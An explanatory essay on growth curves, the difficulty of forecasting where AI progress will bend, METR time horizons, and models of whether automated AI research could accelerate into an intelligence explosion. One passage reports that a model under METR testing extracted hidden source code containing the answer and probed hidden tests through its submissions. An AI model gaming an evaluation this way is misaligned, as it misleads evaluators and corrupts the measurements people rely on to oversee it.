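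Kremer attributes the turn to rising incomes rather than famine. In a more realistic version of his model, population takes time to respond to income, and people can have only so many children however quickly techniques improve. As technology sped up, it eventually outran the population's ability to grow, and income per head began to rise instead of falling back. Extra income keeps more people alive when incomes are low, but at higher incomes people have fewer children. This is partly because better wages make the time spent raising them more costly, and partly because of longer education and a rise in the value of women's time.

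In Kremer's model, technology could keep increasing the number of people the land would support, but people stopped using the extra output to have more children. Human population growth therefore began to slow for a different reason than growth in Gause's cultures, which slowed as the organisms filled the available places or poisoned their surroundings.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

Kremer's equation implies that growth should constantly speed up. Hanson (2000) instead divided the historical record into a sequence of exponential growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The growth rate stays roughly constant within each mode and rises sharply in the change to the next. A society could then grow at a steady rate for thousands of years with no visible sign that the next jump was approaching.

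Part of Kremer's data fits Hanson's description better. There were about 24 times as many people in AD 1 as in 4000 BC, so the population's growth rate should have been about 24 times as high. In fact, the population grew by about 0.07% a year in the thousand years after 4000 BC and by only 0.03% a year in the eight centuries after AD 1. Growth clearly accelerated over longer periods, but far from smoothly.

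Roodman tested the smooth version on gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model lets growth speed up as output rises, but adds random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death. Output exploded by 3000 BC in one simulated history, but had not exploded by AD 5000 in others. Half of the simulated paths that started from 2019 output reached infinity by 2047, give or take 16 years.

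Roodman then tested how well the model predicted later output from earlier data. When he fitted it only to figures up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unexpectedly high, even when the model was fitted to data that included the years before them, so the industrial revolution looks more like a jump than ordinary variation. All four figures since 1990 were unexpectedly low.

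Roodman uses a simple example to show why output could accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by the amount of the previous generation's output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. Output therefore rises from 1 to 4, then to 36, then to 1,764. If technology stayed at one unit, output would only double each generation, to 2, 4 and 8. The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much the economy produces.

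Like Ord, Roodman doesn't expect real growth to follow such a curve to infinity. In another simulation, he added natural resources that production uses up. Output took off as before but collapsed when the resources ran out, so the same tendency to accelerate can end in overshoot.

### How good are the old figures?

All these models depend on guesses about the distant past. The population estimates for dates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used set, joked that they did "not often" pull numbers out of the sky. Blaxter's 1986 estimate for around 5000 BC is about eight times other authorities' figures. If he was right, the population grew by only about a quarter over the next four thousand years, instead of tenfold.

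Output figures add little to this. Roodman's starting point is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Hanson used a series from DeLong (1998), who filled in the missing centuries by assuming that income and population growth had the same relationship as between about 1850 and 1950. A curve fitted to that series therefore partly reflects DeLong's assumption.

Kremer has a good answer to part of the objection, which is that random errors in the population figures should hide his pattern of larger populations growing faster. When an estimate is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, so small populations will seem to grow quickly. McEvedy and Jones also expected population to level off after each major advance, so they are unlikely to have built a steady acceleration into their numbers. There is strong evidence that population grew much faster in 1960 than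 in any ancient millennium, but the data are too poor to show whether the growth rate climbed gradually or in a few jumps.

### Growth after the loop broke

Super-exponential growth is therefore possible in a real system, and with interruptions it lasted far longer than any exponential trend in technology. It ended because extra output stopped leading to extra people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that in the most plausible models, new ideas get harder to find, so even exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. Growth can accelerate if extra output leads to extra people, but not if the population grows at a fixed rate. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from fitting one curve to data from both before and after that change.

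In a reply to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a reader goes further and argues that models of early growth naturally fail this way. That claim is too general to help much in a new case. The human loop continued through several changes of technology before it failed, and a forecaster in 1700 who expected it to fade would have failed to predict the fastest growth in history.

Living standards have not followed an S-curve. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that output per head in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. He explains both this and the earlier acceleration with the same theory of growth, combined with the fall in fertility. Once higher output no longer led to faster population growth, the growth rate of output per head stopped rising, but this did not set a ceiling on output. If ideas keep getting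 harder to find, the growth rate should eventually fall unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Societies have so far kept it rising by moving a larger share of people into research, which cannot go on indefinitely.

Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. With AI, extra output could pay for chips that run more AI researchers, without waiting for the human population to grow.

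## Can a growth curve show in advance where it will bend?

A growth curve seldom shows where it will level off until it has covered about half the distance to its ceiling. Before that, an S-curve and an exponential fit the data about equally well, and forecasters have gone wrong with both. AI growth is also hard to read because the same progress can look straight, steepening or flat depending on the scale.

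### What early data leave open

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know that the flask has room for only a million bacteria. She measures the initial growth rate exactly and extends it as an exponential. Her forecast divided by the true number of bacteria is very nearly 1/(1 − N/K), where N/K is the true population as a share of the ceiling.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Error of the exponential forecast |
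|---|---|
| 1% | 1% too high |
| 10% | 11% too high |
| 25% | 33% too high |
| 50% | 100% too high |
| 90% | 900% too high |

Many real measurements are off by more than 10%, so the errors in the first two rows would disappear in the noise.

Estimating the limit is harder than noticing that growth has slowed. When the flask holds 100,000 cells, an identical culture with room for ten million would hold 109,890, and one with no limit would hold 111,111. The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same counts, and a slightly lower rate would account for much of the remaining difference.

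In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) tested how accurately logistic fits estimate a curve's ceiling, using about 35,000 sets of simulated data. If the data cover at least the first half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten. The uncertainty is larger with less of the curve or noisier data. The simulated data came from true logistic curves with fixed ceilings, and a forecaster can't assume that real growth follows such a curve.

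### Two forecasts of the US population

Both kinds of forecast have failed for the population of the United States. In his annual message to Congress in December 1862, Abraham Lincoln projected 251.7 million people in 1930 by extending the average growth rate since 1790, which was 34.6% per decade. The 1930 census counted about 123 million. The exponential trend had held for seventy years, but the population did not grow by much more than 30% in any later decade.

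Pearl and Reed, who fitted their logistic curve to the censuses up to 1910, made the opposite mistake. They put the ceiling at 197 million and the midpoint in 1914, so their data covered almost exactly the first half of the curve. The curve came within 4% of each of the next four censuses, from 1920 to 1950, but this accuracy revealed very little about the ceiling. The birth rate rose after the Second World War, and the 1970 census counted 203 million people. By 2020 there were 331 million, 68% more than the supposed maximum.

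Official projections of solar power have repeatedly bent too early. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares actual installations with successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Each edition showed annual installations levelling off at about their current number, and each time they kept growing. If they had levelled off, total capacity would still have risen by the same amount every year rather than reaching a ceiling. However, the agency presents these scenarios as the result of existing policies, not as predictions.

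In a third example from the same article, the United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. These cases show that experts can predict a bend too early for years in a row, but not how often this happens, because the article includes only failed forecasts.

### A sigmoid fitted to AI progress

The most prominent attempt to find a bend in AI progress used data from METR, a research nonprofit. METR times experienced engineers on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long the engineers take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's was about four minutes. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019.

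In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that a plateau fits METR's data as well as an exponential does. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found that the curve had already passed its midpoint on 6 June 2025. The best models of that summer had horizons of 1.5 to 2.5 hours by METR's estimates at the time. Since a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, this implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours.

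Ge and colleagues' S-curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes (root mean square), compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But the comparison favours the S-curve, because it was fitted to minimise the error in minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally whether a model manages seconds or hours. Minimising the error in minutes gives the early models almost no influence. The curve has three adjustable parameters, and they are largely determined by the eight of the 15 models that date from September 2024 or later.

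The paper also offers a reason to expect a plateau. It treats a model's capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that developers began to train into models in 2024. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one reaches its midpoint, although the growth rate falls as each one saturates. Another breakthrough as large as reasoning would extend the growth, and they say we can judge whether to expect one only from knowledge of the field.

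They were careful about how much this proved. They tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it, and their models had more parameters than METR's. They also called continued exponential growth plausible. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. According to FAI's *Empiricists vs extrapolators*, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint appeared. METR first estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, then lowered this to about 12 after correcting its method. Even the lower estimate is at least three times the implied ceiling and far above METR's long-run trend, which implied an increase of only about a third in the 11 weeks after GPT-5.1 Codex Max. FAI says the releases effectively debunked the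 paper, which is fair for the curve with a midpoint in 2025. The two-part model was also too low, but its prediction of a plateau from mid-2026 could only be tested with later data.

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Ord notes METR's warning that its existing tasks can't measure anything longer. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a few failures, and a plateau at 20 hours would look much like further doubling.

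Cheating made the estimates even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task and used its submissions to learn about the hidden tests in another. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and included tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. So the predicted plateau had not appeared on tasks where a computer can check the answer, four months after it was due.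 The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made the Wharton curve his main example in May 2026. He accepts that every exponential ends, but points out that knowing this doesn't help predict when. The best way to predict the end is to understand the process. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it doesn't have to guess from the shape of the curve. Alexander thinks forecasters understand some parts of AI progress this way, such as the construction of data centres, but not others, such as why larger models work better.

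For anyone who distrusts such models, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that the trend ends within the next two years.

The calculation assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its duration. If the trend ends within two years, it will have lasted nine years at most, so we must now be in its last two-ninths. A random moment has a 22% chance of falling there. Alexander illustrates the idea with a geyser. A visitor can reasonably expect it to erupt soon if it last erupted ten minutes ago, but not if it last erupted 100,000 years ago.

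The result depends on choices that the rule doesn't settle. The chance of an end within two years is 12.5% if the trend began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, and 50% if it began in 2024, when progress sped up. Alexander also describes the rule both as an average and as a median. The 22% figure is based on the median, which gives the trend an even chance of lasting another seven years. If seven years is the mean, the same family of distributions gives about 40%. He admits he doesn't know what it would mean for AI progress to follow that distribution.

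The assumption that we are observing AI progress at a random moment is also doubtful. A visitor may come across a geyser at any time, but the question of how long AI progress can last is prompted by its speed and very high cost, and both may be clues to the answer. The rule predicts when a trend will change, not how, so the 22% includes the possibility that AI progress speeds up.

Alexander concludes that anyone who expects AI to stop short of some dangerous level has to provide a model of the process or explain why Lindy's Law doesn't apply. Some readers answered that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since nobody has shown that the charts measure anything important. In a 2018 blog post, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) had argued that people who predict an intelligence explosion must explain why the returns would be large enough.

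The rule works better as a check on overconfidence than as a forecast. Anyone sure that the bend is coming this year needs a specific reason. But even on Alexander's figures, the chance of a change within two years is more than one in five, which is too high to ignore.

### The choice of scale

A percentage score can't exceed 100, so it has to flatten however fast the underlying ability grows. Suppose a model has even odds of solving each question in a test, and its odds multiply by 2.7 every year. Over four years, its score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Steady exponential growth in the odds produces an exact logistic curve in the score.

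CITP observed that the best chess programs had gained Elo points at a constant rate for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. On the Elo scale, a player with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If designing better machines is like playing better chess, then exponentially better designers would produce only linear gains, and machine intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line instead of exploding.

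Ord weakens this argument by pointing out that Elo is a logarithm, so the same programs improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. But that doesn't support the case for an explosion either, because neither Elo nor the odds measures how much sooner a better AI researcher would find the next improvement, which the self-improvement loop depends on.

If a quantity would reach infinity by a certain date, so would its logarithm. Switching between the two therefore can't create or remove singular growth, although switching between an unlimited scale and one with a maximum can.

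Ord compares METR's time horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures. If a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work without a fatal mistake, it has an even chance of finishing a 6.6-hour task, which is its time horizon. At 99% the horizon is 69 hours, at 99.9% it is 693 hours, and at 100% it is infinite. The horizon grows about tenfold at each of the first two steps and becomes infinite at the third, while the hourly success rate rises only from 90% to 100%. An infinite horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on tasks like METR's, but Ord stresses that such a model could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

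Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself, but they warn that difficulty might also rise unusually slowly or steeply among longer tasks. The horizon's growth could then speed up or slow down even if AI kept improving at the same pace.

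### A straight line and an exponential

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. Unlike the horizon, it has no natural unit. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, much faster than before. The rise since that date has been nearly linear.

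A straight line on the ECI and an exponential in the horizon describe the same progress. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% reliability. Fifteen points a year is therefore three doublings, or one every four months, which is also the recent doubling time Newsroom America gives for METR's chart. Neither measure shows a bend, but progress might seem steady to someone who saw only the ECI and explosive to someone who saw only the horizon.

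Acceleration is as hard to establish as a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them, which is a better test than the Wharton paper used. Three of its four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of these measures come from benchmarks and could share the same distortions.

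A single speed-up in 2024 also isn't the same as a growth rate that keeps rising. When Hilton questioned how far METR's data support a super-exponential curve, a forecaster who uses one largely agreed with him about the data, but had included the curve mainly for conceptual reasons.

The answer can even depend on which models are in the sample. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models alone could fit a steady trend with one jump at Claude Mythos, but when the company's unreleased models are included, the recent pace looks about 1.9 times as fast as before.

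Extending these trends to real work has produced some large errors. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, AI can by late 2026 complete software tasks that take people months. Naam compared such forecasts with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, AI handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, and those in the scenario were more than 100 times as long.

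Part of this gap comes from timing different people. METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast, a difference *AI 2027* had warned about. Allowing for the full factor of ten still leaves the ECI extrapolations three or four times too high, which is about seven or eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's evidence about the trend is a bigger problem for the forecasts, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than they implied. But four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

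## When does an AI research loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Past growth rarely shows when growth will speed up or slow down, so forecasters need a model of what drives it. For AI research, the model has to compare how much each improvement speeds up research with how much harder the next one is to find. A standard equation in economics makes this comparison and gives a clear threshold for acceleration, but the available estimates fall on both sides of it.

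### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain why economic growth had not sped up even though the number of researchers had risen several times over. In the notation that work on AI now uses, it is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace of progress. It is usually lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 52% faster, and a tenfold increase makes it about four times as fast.

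The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate, which is dA/dt divided by A:

growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β were zero, a fixed staff would produce steady exponential growth in efficiency. With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless the staff grows. With a fixed staff, efficiency would still grow forever, but in the long run only as the square of time.

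Keeping the growth rate of efficiency constant therefore takes a growing amount of labour. The rate stays constant when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as labour. This ratio is r, the return to research. When labour grows exponentially, cumulative research effort doubles at the same pace as labour, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

### When AI does the research

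Eth and Davidson give a simple example of the feedback in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. One AI system writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four systems need 4.5 months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, they take 1.5 months and just over one month, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last and slows down when it takes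 more.

The same reasoning works in Jones's equation. If AI does all the research, labour equals computing power times algorithmic efficiency, or L = CA, where C is the computing power of a fixed stock of chips. Substituting this for L gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency (A) now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the chips can do more research, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, used the same substitution to model AI that speeds up Moore's law.

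Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His r and the return to research pass 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere. For example, when λ is 0.6, a return to research of 3 corresponds to an exponent of only 1.4.

The table shows how the loop behaves when λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 14.3 months | 12 months | 11.2 months | 9.1 months |
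| Tenth doubling | 60 months | 12 months | 6.4 months | 1 month |
| Time to 1,024 times the start | 25 years | 10 years | 7.5 years | 3.9 years |
| Time to a million times the start | 176 years | 20 years | 11 years | 4.1 years |
| Date at which the model reaches infinity | never | never | 15 years | 4.1 years |

When r is just above 1, growth speeds up gradually rather than exploding suddenly. After five years, efficiency is 59 times its starting level at r = 1.2 and 32 times at r = 1, a difference of less than one doubling. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency keeps doubling instead of levelling off as it would in an S-curve.

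This threshold assumes that AI does all the research, but Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers partial automation. A 1% gain in efficiency makes AI more capable, which speeds up research, and growth accelerates only if research speeds up by more than β%. Suppose β is 0.5. With full automation and λ at 0.6, a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up research by 0.6%, and the loop accelerates. If people still have to do some of the work, the same gain might speed up research by only 0.3%. The loop would then fade, even though research would still be faster than it would be without AI.

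### A faster start

Handing the research over to AI could also cause a large one-off jump in speed. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. According to Forethought, the chips that trained such a model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and the number was likely to reach many millions within a few years. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and suggested that full automation might cut this to a month or two. With λ at 0.6, cutting the doubling time from six months to one would take about 20 times as much research labour.

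Such a jump raises the growth rate once, whatever r is, but r determines whether growth then speeds up or slows down. In an example from the same report, the first doubling after automation takes a month and r is 0.7. Eth and Davidson leave out duplicated work, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in the first ten months, which they compare, very roughly, to a year of current AI progress from software and hardware combined. If r were 3 instead, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five, and efficiency in the model would become infinite after 81 days.

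A fast first year after automation would be poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. To show that, each doubling would have to take less time than the last while the stock of chips stayed the same.

### Estimates from other software

Researchers can estimate r without waiting for full automation, because the same equation applies to human research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared gains in software efficiency with the effort that produced them.

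Their best data covered Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its Elo gains into efficiency, counting about 99 points as one doubling, and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day on a shared platform. The equation fitted best with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which makes r about 0.83. The standard error is 0.15, so r is probably below 1 but could plausibly be 1.

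A cruder method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This gives 55% divided by 23%, or about 2.4, which is nearly three times the more careful estimate and on the other side of the threshold. The cruder method works only if both quantities have been growing steadily, but Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network.

Erdil and colleagues had only one efficiency growth figure for each of four other fields, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. One figure can't determine λ and β separately, so they started from a deliberately vague assumption that r was equally likely to be above or below 1 and had a 90% chance of being between 0.03 and 37.5. They then worked out how far each field's figure narrowed this range.

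| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error, and its figure measures how much experience a program needs rather than how much computation. SAT solvers check whether logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under simple constraints.

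All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Erdil and colleagues also inferred the doubling time for SAT solvers indirectly. They started from a paper that reported that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware, and combined this with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles every two years.

Outside software, returns look much lower. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.25 for the productivity of the whole US economy, near the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues had found. But they could not statistically rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, so this estimate also depends on the equation being right.

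The estimate of r depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. In a young field, the number of specialists grows much faster than the number of people in the wider discipline, so a narrow count gives a lower r than a broad one. Leaving out an input that was also growing makes r look too high. For example, more powerful chips may have produced some of the gains in computer vision, but the calculation attributes all of them to researchers.

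### From computer vision to an automated laboratory

Eth and Davidson started from the estimate for computer vision, a branch of modern AI, and adjusted it. They also considered algorithms in general, which had improved by a median of 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. These rates suggest an r of about 4, though they warned readers to treat this estimate with particular caution.

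Eth and Davidson adjusted the computer vision figure for r upward for two reasons. First, it covers only the efficiency of training, but developers also improve models after training and find ways to run them faster. These gains multiply one another, so they might raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, research also produces new abilities, which efficiency doesn't fully capture and which might double r again. After these adjustments, their best guess was an r of about 1 to 4.

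They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because all the past gains had come while computing power was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could run fewer and smaller experiments than if that growth continued.

The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are large compared with the distance from the threshold. The final range also covers very different outcomes. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes one month, a thousandfold gain takes less than five months with an r of 2 and ten years with an r of 0.5. Eth and Davidson concluded that an explosion driven by software alone was "at least decently likely", which fits a range centred a little above 1, but they also said that nobody could be confident either way.

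This use of past growth rates assumes that λ will stay the same when AI takes over the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges this assumption in the conventional model because limits on parallel research could slow the loop. Human fields usually add researchers over years, but an automated laboratory could multiply its workforce a hundredfold within months. If most of the new workers had to wait for one another's results, λ would be lower than in the past. Because r is λ/β, halving λ would reduce the estimate for computer vision from 1.44 to 0.72.

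### The case for fast growth

Yudkowsky thinks the record of human research is a poor guide to the loop, because human researchers could never upgrade their own brains. He looked to evolution for evidence about better brains. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzees', and our ancestors' brains kept growing over a few million years without any sign that each gain required exponentially stronger natural selection. He inferred that the returns to better thinking don't fall off steeply.

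Ord points out that because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. An AI researcher could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive. Ord therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

Both arguments are reasonable, but neither gives a value for r. Evolution is a single case, and it increased brain size through a very different process from research. A model that leaves out one source of growth can still overestimate total growth if its r is too high.

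Besides improving its software, AI could speed up its own progress by improving chip technology or helping to produce more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of being strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop about 65%, and the chip production loop 80%.

These loops can reinforce each other. If AI researchers improve both software and chips, and each improvement adds to the research labour available for both, growth accelerates when r for software plus r for chips is above 1. Eth and Davidson report a past r of about 7 for computing hardware, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though they think both may be somewhat too high. Software progress with an r of 0.5 would fade on its own, but not if it were combined with progress in chips with an r anywhere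 near those estimates.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to a network of research sectors and adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, which they set up to match recent AI progress. When AI did all the software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as automation spread fast enough.

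The equation for r leaves out the time it takes to make new chips, so adding the two returns overstates the chance of a fast explosion.

### Thorstad and Chollet

The philosopher David Thorstad argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*. He argues in part that ideas get harder to find, citing work by Bloom and colleagues on chips. He also argues that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought much smaller gains in what computers achieve, for example at chess.

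The rising difficulty of improving chips does not by itself mean that the loop would fade, because the equation already includes rising difficulty, as β. Research effort on chips doubled a little over four times while chip density doubled about 20 times, which gives an r of nearly 5, in line with Eth and Davidson's figure for graphics chips. If denser chips had increased the number of chip researchers in the same proportion, progress would have sped up greatly.

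Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer because, under the condition for partial automation, a step that AI can't speed up reduces the percentage by which better AI speeds up research. Davidson and colleagues reply that automation could remove such steps faster than they become bottlenecks, but whether it could depends on what the steps are.

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science is already a self-improving system, because discoveries give scientists better tools for making further discoveries. Yet in his view science has progressed roughly linearly while the effort put into it has grown exponentially, because each field becomes harder to advance and a larger scientific community finds it harder to share what it knows. He also argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language,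 books, tools and institutions, so a better brain on its own would not achieve much more.

Later that year, Yudkowsky replied to the claim that intelligence lies mainly in civilisation by appealing again to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He argued that civilisation greatly extends what a human brain can do, but that human brains built it in the first place, which chimpanzee brains never did.

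Data on algorithms are a more direct test of Chollet's claim about science. The efficiency of computer vision doubled about every nine months for a decade, so the gains were exponential rather than linear. If exponentially growing effort had brought only linear gains, r would have shrunk towards zero. Whether science as a whole looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as with Elo ratings. Chollet could still be right about abilities that efficiency doesn't measure. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI capabilities did not, if each gain in efficiency added less than the last to what AI could do.

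### What the equation assumes

Jones's equation keeps λ and β constant, so each doubling of efficiency makes the next one harder by the same factor, and no level is out of reach. Growth therefore fades without hitting a ceiling when r is below 1, and always leads to infinity when r is above 1. Both results come from raising A to a fixed power, not from anything observed about AI.

Ord also considers an equation in which the pace of progress is proportional to A log A. This could happen if A counted AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Growth would keep speeding up forever without reaching infinity at any date.

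Forethought gives some reasons for preferring the fixed power. For example, the costs of transistors and solar panels fell for several decades by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production. But the evidence for AI is mostly indirect, and Eth and Davidson say this assumption is one of the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

They also expect r to fall eventually, reaching zero at the highest level that a fixed stock of chips can support. Suppose that r starts at 2 and drops by 0.1 after each doubling, with λ still at 0.6 and the first doubling still taking 12 months. The doublings get shorter until the eleventh, which takes three months. Once r drops below 1, they lengthen again. The nineteenth takes about three and a half years, the twentieth 18 years and the twenty-first more than 700, after which r is zero and no more doublings occur.

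The result is an S-curve with a ceiling about two million times the starting level. Three years in, r would still be about 1.7, and a forecaster who treated it as constant would predict an explosion. That forecast would be right about the direction of the next several doublings but would give no information about the ceiling.

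## How strong is the loop at AI companies now?

AI has probably made Anthropic's models improve more than 1.5 times as fast as they would have without it. It is much less certain whether the loop could keep speeding up without more people or chips. Estimates of the loop's strength range from about a tenth of what that would require to slightly more than enough, mainly because nobody has measured well how much a more capable AI adds to research.

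### Three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues follow a small improvement around the loop. More capable AI adds to research effort, more effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable. Each step has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The product of the three elasticities is the size of the improvement after one trip around the loop, as a multiple of its original size. If the product is above 1, the improvement grows with each trip, and progress accelerates even if the number of staff and chips stays fixed.

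| Step | Elasticity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort makes algorithms more efficient (the return to research, r) | 1 | Efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year |
| Efficient algorithms make AI more capable | 6.5 | The rise in ECI scores with training compute |
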